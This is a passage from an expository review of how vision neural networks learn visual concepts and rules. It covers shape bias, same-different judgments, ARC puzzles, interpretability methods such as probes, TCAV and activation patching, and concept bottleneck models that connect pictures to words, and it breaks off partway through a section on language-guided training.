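N_shape is the number of images the network classifies by shape, and N_texture is the number it classifies by texture. If a network follows the shape on 30 of 100 images, the texture on 50 and neither on 20, its shape bias is 30/80, or about 0.38. Because the calculation leaves out images where the network follows neither, a network can have a high shape bias while recognising very little. For example, a network that follows the shape on three images, the texture on one and neither on 96 has a shape bias of 0.75.

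The test has other problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows that the supposed textures can contain outlines of the objects they came from. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training meant to reduce reliance on texture did. Such training may therefore teach a network to ignore the background more than to recognise shapes.

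Newer networks seem less dependent on texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear readouts on the features of recent transformers to separate objects from their backgrounds. For most of the networks, the readouts still worked with randomly replaced textures, and they also worked on randomly generated shapes, so familiar outlines can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the features contain information about shape, but it doesn't show that a classifier will use shape when texture also predicts the label. Training also seems to affect how much networks use shape, since *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that they used it more after training modelled on how human vision develops.

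### One feature or several?

People and macaques find one-feature categories easier to learn than categories that combine two features. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, tested whether neural networks do too. They used eight rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A network with one layer between input and output learned both types of category equally fast. A network with a second, smaller layer learned the one-feature category faster, as people did. It had no built-in attention weights like those in the exemplar model.

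These networks received each rectangle as a list of zeros and ones that already separated height from line position, not as an image. In a second experiment, the networks received images of computer-generated faces, and both shallow and deep networks learned the supposedly easier categories faster. But those categories were two families of similar faces, and the harder ones mixed the families, so the result may only mean that similar faces are easier to group. Hanson and colleagues also measured how quickly the networks learned the training items, which doesn't show what rule they would apply to new items.

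### Same or different?

All these rules are about the features of a single object. "The two objects are the same" is a rule about the relation between two objects, and neither object predicts the answer by itself.

A linear readout can't judge sameness from the two objects' separate features. Let a and b be 1 if the left and right objects are red and 0 if they are blue, and suppose the readout answers "same" whenever w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. The scores for the two matching pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The scores for the two mismatched pairs, (0,1) and (1,0), add up to exactly the same total. That total would have to be positive for the matching pairs and negative for the mismatched ones, which is impossible, so earlier layers of the network have to make the comparison. ("More fingers than buttons" is easier in this respect. If the two counts are among the features,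 weights of 1 and −1 are enough.)

Early networks were bad at learning rules about whether objects are the same. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) trained nine types of small network on 23 visual problems and found that they were consistently worse at judging sameness than at judging how objects were arranged. People, by contrast, need only a few examples of each problem. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, many researchers took the networks' failure as a general limit of networks without feedback connections.

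Deeper networks then solved the basic problem. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets exceeded 99% accuracy on images with two random shapes, while the shallower AlexNet stayed at chance. But *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non--Local Tasks* (2021) argues that the different shapes in these images rarely look alike, so a very rough comparison is enough.

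Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, used a harder generalisation test. They kept the rule but changed the style of the objects, for example to arrows or polygons. Even after training on a wider range of styles, the networks succeeded only when the new images closely resembled the training images. Puebla told Nautilus magazine that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves.

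### What changed the result?

Earlier training on photographs helped. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that had different earlier training on 6,400 labelled pairs of objects. Some learned from squiggles and others from plain grey shapes. The researchers then tested them on new objects of the same kind and on seven other sets, including handwritten characters and photographs of objects.

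| Earlier training | Same-different training | New objects of the same kind | Average on seven other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Squiggles | 52% | 53% |
| Images with category labels | Squiggles | 95% | 59% |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | Squiggles | 99.5% | 97% |
| Images with category labels | Grey shapes | 99.6% | 91% |
| Images with captions (CLIP) | Grey shapes | 99.8% | 92% |

The vision-only model did almost as well as CLIP after learning from grey shapes, so a network doesn't need captions to learn a fairly general rule about sameness. If researchers had tested only squiggles, CLIP would have seemed to have a large advantage. The 91% average is slightly inflated because two of the seven sets contained the same shapes with their colour or texture restored; without those two, it is 88%. Both networks that learned from grey shapes were close to chance on squiggles, at 58% for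 the vision-only model and 56% for CLIP.

The training objects determine which rules fit the labels. In one set of coloured shapes, objects labelled "different" always differed in colour, texture and shape, so the rule "same colour" fit the labels as well as "same in every way". After training on these, CLIP gave the label "same" to 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on grey shapes, it gave that label to only 2% of such pairs.

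Despite scoring 97%, CLIP may not have learned exactly the rule the researchers had in mind. It usually treated mirror images as the same, and its accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 98% to 52% when the "different" pairs were mirror images. Treating mirror images as the same is reasonable for everyday objects, since a cup is still the same cup when it faces the other way. The network also got 80–90% right on realistic 3D scenes in which the same object appeared at different angles.

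The method of training can matter as much as the images. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks that had failed in 2018. With ordinary training on ten styles of object, they were still at chance on most of them. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn each style. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that minimise the total error Σ L_t(φ) over the styles t. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that minimise

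Σ L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ))

The expression in brackets gives the network's weights after a small learning step on style t, and α is the step's size. In practice, the network learns from four to ten labelled images of one style, then classifies three new ones. Weights that only suit particular arrows or polygons do badly, because the next batch has a different style.

A network with six convolutional layers was now almost perfect on all ten styles. When Gupta and colleagues left one style out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for most styles and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. This is strong evidence against Puebla's forecast. The test was probably somewhat easier than the 2022 test, though, because in meta-learning the network normally gets a few labelled examples of the new style before it answers.

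Networks can also learn rules about relations between relations. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. Two matching circles go with two matching squares, for example, but not with a circle and a star. Children under 6 find this hard. DINOv2, a vision-only model, and CLIP each got at least 97% right on held-out images. These scores don't show whether the networks compare whole objects internally.

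Some networks still fail to learn a rule from labelled examples. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained people and a network on pairs that could match in colour, texture or shape. With new colours, textures and shapes, people were right about 80% of the time, while the network never got above 62%. The network was built from two copies of AlexNet, so the result is weak evidence about newer networks.

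### Can vision-only models solve puzzles?

In the experiments on sameness, networks saw thousands of examples of one rule. Puzzles are a harder test because each has a new rule and only a few examples. In a Bongard problem, named after a collection from 1970, the pictures on the left follow one rule and those on the right follow another, such as "one figure" and "two figures". Recent tests mostly use models that have learned language. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) reports that five such models were 73% to 100% accurate at telling one figure from two, which was among their easiest distinctions. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) also tests vision-language models, with and without the rule.

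Vision-only models have done better on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to four examples of a grid before and after some change, such as a reflection or objects falling to the bottom. The solver has to apply the same change to a new grid and get every cell right, and usually gets two attempts.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a transformer with 18 million weights only on ARC-style grids. For each new puzzle, they trained it further on that puzzle's examples and on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them. The model then answered 510 versions of the new grid, which differed in size, position and other respects, and submitted its two most common answers. It solved 54.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original test. A combination of several models solved 60.4%, about the same as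 the average person (60.2%).

Two later models, from *LoopViT* (2026) and *TraceViT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly revise their answer before submitting it. The *TraceViT* model also learned from correct intermediate steps. The table includes the language model GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Model | Original puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Harder puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model from Hu and colleagues | 54.5% | 8.3% |
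| LoopViT, large version | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| TraceViT, large version | 67.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 85.0% |

A small network can learn many new visual rules from a few examples without learning any sentences, but it needs a lot of training first. Hu and colleagues first trained their network on 400 other puzzles, which a program had expanded to about 400,000 pairs of grids. Without this stage, it solved only 26.4% of the test puzzles. The grids are much simpler than photographs, because each cell has one of ten colours and the network receives the colour directly.

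GPT-5.5 helped break TraceViT's training puzzles into steps, so language played a part in preparing the network. TraceViT itself saw only grids, and the steps raised a smaller version's score by just 1.6 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scores much higher than TraceViT on the harder puzzles, which combine several rules. GPT-5.5's size and training data could explain much of the gap, but the format of the puzzles may matter too. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) argues that images show a grid's overall layout well, while text makes it easier to apply a rule exactly, cell by cell.

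A correct answer is good evidence that a network has found a rule that works, since a random grid would almost never match in every cell. But each puzzle has only one or two test grids, so a different rule could sometimes give the same answer. The failures are easier to interpret. For 23.8% of the original puzzles, none of TraceViT's 510 answers was correct, so choosing better among them wouldn't have helped.

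## How can one tell whether a classifier contains a concept or a rule?

Suppose an image classifier sorts drawings of imaginary animals perfectly by the builder rule (at least two of an angular body, spots and long legs). It might detect the three features separately and count them, or it might respond to an overall builder-like look. It might also depend on how closely a new drawing resembles the ones it trained on. To find out, researchers have to examine how the classifier processes the image internally.

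A network that counts could do it very simply. It could give body, spots and legs a value of 1 or 0 each, calculate

score = body + spots + legs − 1.5

and answer "builder" when the score is above zero. If researchers could then switch the internal value for spots on or off and leave everything else alone, the answers should change in only one of these three cases:

| Other two features | Spots switched on | Spots switched off |
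|---|---|---|
| Neither present | digger (−0.5) | digger (−1.5) |
| One present | builder (0.5) | digger (−0.5) |
| Both present | builder (1.5) | builder (0.5) |

Switching the internal value for neck length should not change the classifier's answer if it uses the rule, because the rule ignores necks. If the classifier relied on resemblance to its training drawings instead, neck length could matter, much as it did for the people who were misled by a nearly identical drawing.

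Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the network counts features or measures similarity to an ideal builder, because the two are equivalent on these three features. The experiment can show that the network holds three separate values, weights them equally and ignores everything else, which is about all that "it uses the rule" can mean here.

### Decodable does not mean used

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a linear readout that researchers train on the activity in any one layer without changing the network. If the probe can predict from that activity whether new animals have spots, the layer contains information about spots in an easily readable form.

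A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. For example, a layer might contain two numbers, one for spots and one for neck length, and the readout might give them weights of 1 and 0. A probe would recover neck length perfectly, although neck length has no effect on the answer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches of this kind in a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which it updates from layer to layer. An extra summary token collects information from the others and feeds the final readout. The network counted the shapes in its test images without error.

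Huang and Chang compared probes with activation patching, which copies some internal activity from a model's run on one image into its run on another to see whether the answer changes. One image had two objects, and the other had only one of them. If the token for the shared object describes only that object, copying it from the first run into the second shouldn't change the answer. In the middle layers, though, it changed the answer from one to two. Probes recovered the total count only weakly from such tokens, so information that a probe can barely detect may still influence the answer.

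In the final layers, probes could decode the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer, partly because the readout uses only the summary token. The results for the summary token are more informative. Probes could decode the count from it by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang suggest that other tokens were still adding new information to it.

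This result comes from one network and a very simple kind of image, and a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. Still, it shows that neither a successful nor a failed probe for "spots" would settle whether the builder classifier uses spots.

### How does the output change along a concept's direction?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), which takes the model's output into account. To test the concept "striped", researchers collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the activity the two sets produce in one layer of the model. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

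The next step is to calculate whether a tiny move in that direction would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and h turns that activity into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the move helps:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

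A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines.

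TCAV counts only the direction of each effect, so a trivial influence can get a perfect score. If neck length added 0.001 to the builder score, its TCAV score would be 1, the same as for spots. The results are also unreliable for concepts that have almost no effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that S(x) is then close to zero, so small errors in the vector can flip the result from one run to the next, and more example pictures don't fix this. Their version replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one.

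The vector can be wrong too. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that a common way of calculating it can produce arbitrary scores for a concept the network is insensitive to. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors can mix concepts. If most of the spotted animals in the examples also had long legs, the "spots" vector would point partly towards long legs.

A classifier that identifies builders by counting features should get high TCAV scores for angular bodies, spots and long legs. A classifier that uses a single measure of builder-like appearance should too, if all three features increase that measure. High TCAV scores are therefore some evidence that a concept affects the answer, but not that the network represents it separately from other concepts.

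### Two stages in a network that judges sameness

To show that a network represents two properties separately, researchers can change one representation and check that the other still works. Lepori and colleagues did this in 2024 with transformers that judged whether two objects had the same colour and shape, or whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. They tested the steps of the transformers' calculations as well as the answers.

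Lepori and colleagues first looked at attention heads, which move information between patches in a transformer. In the network that started from CLIP, heads in the first half mostly moved information within a single object, and later heads mostly moved it elsewhere. In the task with two pairs, attention within objects peaked first, then attention between the two objects of a pair, then attention between pairs, which is the order in which a person might solve the problem. They called the early part a perceptual stage and the later part a relational stage.

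Attention patterns show only where information could go, so the researchers also changed the network's activity directly. Suppose the image contains a red circle and a blue circle, and the network answers "different". The researchers replaced the part of the activity that coded the blue circle's colour with the corresponding part from another image, which contained a red object. If that part really carries colour, the answer should change to "same".

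These swaps worked in the first few layers for both colour and shape, and changing one property didn't disturb the other. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps did no better than chance. One would want this kind of evidence for spots and legs in the builder classifier. However, a computer searched for the parts of the activity that made the swaps succeed, and critics have pointed out that such searches can find changes that work even though the network doesn't normally operate that way. A control experiment supported the researchers' interpretation.

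The researchers tested the relational stage by replacing both objects' colours with the same made-up code. A network that had only memorised which familiar colours match should fail this test. The network did well with codes made by adding two real ones and fairly well with blends, but it failed with randomly generated codes. Its comparison was therefore more general than a list of known objects, but it still depended on codes like those from training.

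The task with two pairs requires first deciding whether each pair matches. A probe could read this decision almost perfectly from about layer 5 onward. When the researchers added the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5, the network behaved as if the pair didn't match. The same change mostly failed in deeper layers, even though the probe could still read the decision there. Adding the direction for "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect, so merely disturbing the activity wasn't enough to change the answer.

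At layer 5, then, the judgment was both decodable and used. Later it was still decodable, but changing it there no longer mattered.

### What happens when a stage is missing?

DINO, an older relative of DINOv2, did not develop these stages on the task with two pairs, and networks that started with random weights did badly. Lepori and colleagues then gave the randomly initialised networks two extra training objectives. One encouraged separate codes for shape and colour, and the other encouraged attention to move from single objects to pairs and then between pairs. Each shape appeared with only a few colours in training, so the researchers could test new combinations.

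| Task | Extra objective | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 77% | 76% |
| Two objects | Separate codes | 95% | 86% |
| Two objects | Stages | 94% | 92% |
| Two pairs | None | 50% | 50% |
| Two pairs | Separate codes | 54% | 54% |
| Two pairs | Stages | 50% | 50% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94% | 77% |

Either objective alone greatly improved performance on the simpler task, but the harder one needed both. Even with both, the network was much less accurate with new combinations, so it had not learned a fully general rule. Across six kinds of network, those with more separate codes for shape and colour also generalised better, but six is a small number for a correlation. The table is better evidence because the researchers changed the training themselves.

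The images were mostly simple shapes that fitted neatly into the transformer's patches, which made it much easier to find and change the code for one object. In photographs, a network also has to work out which patches belong together. To apply the builder rule to a picture of two animals, for example, it has to check for the spots and the legs on the same animal.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2, but only 76.3% with a network trained to fill in hidden patches. This probe multiplied the activity of the two patches, which worked better than adding it.

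Scrambling this signal in DINOv2 lowered its score on separating individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the signal is useful, although scrambling could also have damaged other information. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between the signal and performance.

### When objects and relations compete

In a newer experiment, *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match pictures by overall resemblance or by a relation, much as the ziblet experiments tested whether children go by looks or category. They showed models two pictures with the same pattern, such as small-large-small, and gave both the same invented name. The models then chose which of two new pictures had that name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern.

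In models that usually chose the pattern, the early layers still grouped the pictures by their objects, and later layers grouped them by relation. Patching also showed that a few attention heads had most of the influence on the choice. When the researchers switched off the three most important relational heads in Google's Gemma-4-26B, its direct answers fell to chance, but it returned to 100% when it reasoned step by step in words.

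These models learned from language as well as images, so the result doesn't show that a vision-only model does the same. But it is consistent with the sequence that Lepori and colleagues found. It also shows that one model can reach the same answer through two mechanisms, so finding one of them doesn't prove that every correct answer depends on it.

### What do the parts of ordinary image classifiers do?

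The experiments so far started with a concept the researchers already had in mind. Sparse autoencoders search for candidate features without being told what to find. They are useful because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity x as a combination of a few items from a large set:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line calculates how strongly each candidate feature is present and keeps only the k strongest. The second line rebuilds the original activity from those features. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. If the builder classifier has a separate code for spots, one of the candidates might respond almost only to spots.

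*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes how researchers labelled about 6,600 such features by hand, across every layer of three transformers, and then traced which ones contributed to particular answers. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, green features came first, round shapes appeared by layer 6 and round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape. In a standard classifier, the traced features scored 94% on a measure of how well they reproduced its output, compared with 30% for features picked at random.

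This looks like the rule "green and round", but it could also be a sum in which each property adds some evidence. Suppose the apple score is 10 with both features and 2 with neither. Removing either feature might lower the score to 6 if their contributions add up, but should lower it to 2 if the network requires both. The tracing method estimates how much each feature contributes along its connections, which doesn't by itself distinguish these cases.

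The classifier's evidence for "freight car" came from containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is a shortcut, since it is common on freight cars but doesn't define them. After researchers removed shortcut features like this for seven classes, the classifier ranked pictures that belonged to the class above pictures with only the shortcut 90% of the time, up from 85%. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This suggests that graffiti added to the score but wasn't required. However, seven classes are less than 1% of the 1,000 in ImageNet, so overall accuracy could stay almost the same even if the classifier became noticeably worse at recognizing freight cars.

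Other researchers trace the connections between a network's components. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) keep a chosen set of connections working normally on a picture of, for example, a zebra, and feed the other connections activity from the same picture with the zebra painted out. If the network still recognises the zebra, the chosen connections are sufficient. The researchers found sufficient sets that used only a small fraction of the network. This is good evidence of where the calculation happens, but weaker evidence of whether it is a rule.

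Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract ideas, such as "angry", in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire became more common in later layers. In CLIP, adding strong noise to the most important half of the traced activity cut the probability of the correct answer to about a seventh, while similar noise elsewhere had almost no effect.

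Fire is a cue for anger, not part of its definition, so these pathways look more like accumulated evidence than a checklist. But the method assumes that contributions roughly add up, so it is better at finding sums than exact combinations. The pathways also aren't necessarily sums of similarity in the exemplar model's sense. That would require comparing a picture with particular remembered pictures, and these features respond to colours, shapes and parts.

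The networks that judge sameness provide stronger evidence of something like a rule. A weighted sum of the two objects' separate features can't give the right answers, and the interventions changed the outcome of the comparison as expected.

### Are words like "spots" and "graffiti" the right names?

One objection to this work is that people may read their own concepts into the network. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first. The vector may have captured what chief executives wear in photographs and nothing about running a company. A label such as "graffiti" could mislead in the same way if the feature really responds to bright, irregular marks.

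Some features may have no good name. The researchers who labelled the 6,600 features found the middle layers hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects. People who have to label a feature may choose the nearest familiar word, and the researchers acknowledge that labelling is partly subjective.

Researchers have tried to reduce this problem by checking one another's labels. In a blind test, sixteen non-experts also found the features easier to interpret than single units. Ding and colleagues asked people whether their automatic labels described colours and shapes, objects, text or abstract ideas. The labels matched the majority's choice for 84.6% of the 319 items with a majority. This supports the broad types, but a feature correctly labelled as "object" can still be given the wrong object's name.

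A feature's name can be tested by checking the predictions that follow from it. If a feature in the builder classifier means "spots", it should respond to spots of any colour on any body, and not to stripes. Switching it off should make the classifier label an animal with spots and one other builder feature as a digger, but still label an animal with all three builder features as a builder. If the feature also responds to stripes, "high-contrast pattern" would be a better name. The classifier could then sort every drawing in its test set correctly, if none had stripes, and still misclassify a striped animal.

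## Can a vision-only model be given a rule in words?

A vision-only model has no input for text, and writing the builder rule across the picture would only change some pixels. Methods for connecting words to such a model range from adding a short list of named features, which is enough if a person translates the rule by hand, to attaching a complete language model.

### Naming the features

Engineers can split a classifier into two parts, so that a picture x gets the category

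y = f(g(x))

Here g scores the picture on several named attributes, such as "spots", and f turns those scores into a category. In 2009, Christoph Lampert and colleagues used this idea for zero-shot classification, the recognition of categories without any training pictures of them. If g has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses, an f that requires both can pick out a zebra. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed concept bottleneck models, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes as networks whose output depends on the image only through the predicted attributes.

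The builder rule needs three attributes: an angular body, spots and long legs. Suppose g gives a new drawing scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The simplest f rounds each score to 1 or 0 and answers "builder" if the total is at least 2. Here the total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the answer is "builder". If the scores are independent probabilities, f can instead calculate the chance that at least two features are present:

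0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77

The last term, about 0.14, is the chance that all three are present. If somebody changes the rule to "all three", f now outputs "digger", and g needs no retraining or examples of builders.

So a vision-only model can apply a new verbal rule if a person turns the rule into f, but the model doesn't understand the sentence itself. Training g also requires pictures labelled for each attribute, so the model couldn't apply a rule about tails until somebody had labelled tails in the training pictures.

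### What leaks past the names?

Concept bottleneck models usually learn f from labelled categories instead of getting it from a person. The learned f can then exploit anything in the scores that helps, including information that has nothing to do with the attribute's name. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose g gives these scores for spots:

| Animal | Score for "spots" |
|---|---|
| Spotted builder | 0.9 |
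| Spotted digger | 0.7 |
| Plain builder | 0.3 |
| Plain digger | 0.1 |

Every score is correct about spots when rounded to 0 or 1. But a flexible f could compute the category from this score alone, without using information about bodies or legs.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each attribute i with a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025):

CTL_i = max(0, I(c_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i*, y)/H(y))

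H(y) is the uncertainty about the category, in bits. I(c_i, y) is how much the predicted score c_i reduces that uncertainty, and I(c_i*, y) is how much the attribute's true value reduces it. If all eight combinations of the three builder features are equally common, half the animals are builders, so H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether an animal really has spots reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.19 bits, while the scores in the table reduce it by the whole bit, so the leakage is about 0.81.

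Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the classifier less accurate (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found average leakage scores of 0.05 for the ordinary concept bottleneck, about 0.10 and 0.11 for two variants, and 0.002 for a third. The third variant predicts the category from the image and not from its attributes, so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the named attributes decide the answer.

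A more direct check is to retrain the model with the attribute labels attached to the wrong images. If it still sorts new images well, it must be using information other than what the attribute names describe. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this check and one other, and found strong leakage in a design that gets its attribute scores without human labels. The leakage came through the continuous scores, from which f could infer the category.

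One remedy is to round the scores before passing them to f, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. With three rounded scores and a handwritten builder rule, very little information can leak. However, the score named "spots" could still measure something else, in which case f would apply the rule perfectly to the wrong feature.

### Can a linear map connect pictures to words?

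Labelling pictures for every attribute is slow, so researchers have tried connecting the vision encoder to a model that already represents words. The simplest connection is a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the encoder's features plus a constant. Like a linear probe, it can only pick up information that is already easy to read from those features.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, mapped the features of vision-only models to those of CLIP's image encoder. They put the same ImageNet pictures through both networks and chose the weights W and constants b that minimise

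Σ ‖Wᵀf_s(x) + b − f_t(x)‖²

where f_s(x) is the vision-only model's features for picture x and f_t(x) is CLIP's. This step uses no captions. CLIP's text encoder then turns a phrase such as "red food" into a list of numbers, and the researchers compare that list with the mapped features of any picture. They can try a new phrase without any further training.

Transformers trained without labels or captions were 85% accurate at sorting pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, compared with about 6% for guessing. Most of the vision-only models also recognised colours better than CLIP, but they were barely better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that these models never learned what separates one digit from another because it doesn't help them understand ImageNet photographs.

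The method can also handle simple rules. To find a dog on a beach at sunset, the researchers scored every picture separately for "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset", and kept those that scored far above average on all three. To find an orange cat that isn't indoors, they required a low score for "indoors". This worked better than encoding the whole description at once, partly because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. As with the builder rule, the network scores the features and a few lines of code handle "and" and "not". The same code could easily check whether a picture has at least two of the features. However, the evidence for these searches is only a handful of retrieved pictures, and their accuracy wasn't measured.

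Moayeri and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck this way, with 28 attributes and no attribute labels in training. It reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that received the true attributes. But the attribute scores were only moderately good. Given one picture with an attribute and one without, they ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. One would expect such noisy scores to lower accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. Leakage is a likely explanation, because f was trained on the continuous scores, and 28 of them can carry a lot of information besides the attributes they are named after.

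### Looks get through more easily than names

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) used a linear map to feed images into GPT-J, a language model that had learned only from text. The researchers trained only this map. They compared three image encoders by how often the resulting descriptions named the right animal.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Named the right animal |
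|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | Images with category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 13% |

All three encoders passed on visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, about equally well. So with BEIT, the language model could often identify what kind of features the animal had but not whether it was a hippo or an elephant. When answering questions about pictures after four examples, the BEIT version scored 31.7%, below the 37.0% of a version without access to the pictures.

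BEIT's 13% is a poor guide to what vision-only models in general can pass on. It is much lower than Moayeri and colleagues' 85%, but choosing among 17 broad categories is easier than naming a species. The encoders also differ. BEIT learned by filling in hidden patches, and a network trained in a similar way was much worse than DINOv2 at showing which patches belong to the same object.

This division is fairly favorable for a rule like the builder rule, because the rule depends on visible properties, which get through, and not on the animal's name.

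*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) examined BEIT combined with GPT-J and found that the mapped image features have no interpretable meaning of their own. The linear map therefore does not translate an image into words like "spots", and the language model's layers have to derive meaning from the mapped features.

### Can a language model supply a word the pictures never came with?

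A language model also encodes facts about categories that no picture shows, such as that koalas are animals. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether it can apply this knowledge to pictures. They connected the vision-only encoder DINOv2 to language models from the Qwen3 family through a small two-layer network, and trained only that network.

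The experiment used 17,336 photographs from THINGS, showing 1,216 kinds of object. In training, the system answered questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?". In the strictest version, no training question contained any of 53 broader words, such as "animal", "bird" or "tool". The researchers then asked the system questions containing those words about new photographs.

They also trained versions with the wrong names. In one, they shuffled names within each broad category, so a penguin might be called a crow. In the other, they shuffled names across categories, so a kayak might be called a crow and hummus a cardinal. The scores below are for the largest language model, Qwen3-8B. They average performance on "yes" and "no" answers, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

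| Names in training | Score on the withheld words |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| (Always giving the commoner answer) | 39.2 |

With correct names, the system usually classified pictures correctly as showing an animal or not, although it had never been given a picture paired with the word "animal". With smaller language models, replacing the pre-trained weights with random ones brought the score close to chance, so the knowledge had come from text. SigLIP, an encoder trained with captions, did not do reliably better than DINOv2.

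The system seems to need a group of similar-looking pictures to attach a word like "bird" to. If it were reasoning with a rule (this is a crow, crows are birds, so this is a bird), it should also conclude that a kayak is a bird once it has learned to call kayaks crows. On that test it scored 50, about chance. It also did better with broad categories whose members look more alike, while how well the language model had learned a category from text made no detectable difference.

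Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by swapping names between whole categories, so that all the birds, for example, got the names of school supplies. The pictures in each category still looked alike but had the wrong kind of name. The system scored 51.5 on the withheld words, against 57.5 without the swap, and the difference wasn't reliable. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that visual coherence helps. But both scores are close to the 50 expected from guessing, so this small experiment is weak evidence of how far the language model's knowledge can override the pictures.

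They had also hoped to withhold a spatial word by teaching the system "below" and then testing it on "above", but the system never learned the training task well enough for the test to be meaningful. A rule about how things are arranged may therefore be harder to convey than one about what they are.

### Using language only in training

Language can also shape a vision model while it learns and then disappear. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, wrote a description of each category and used a frozen language model to turn it into a list of numbers. They then trained an image classifier on the usual labels with an extra term in the error:

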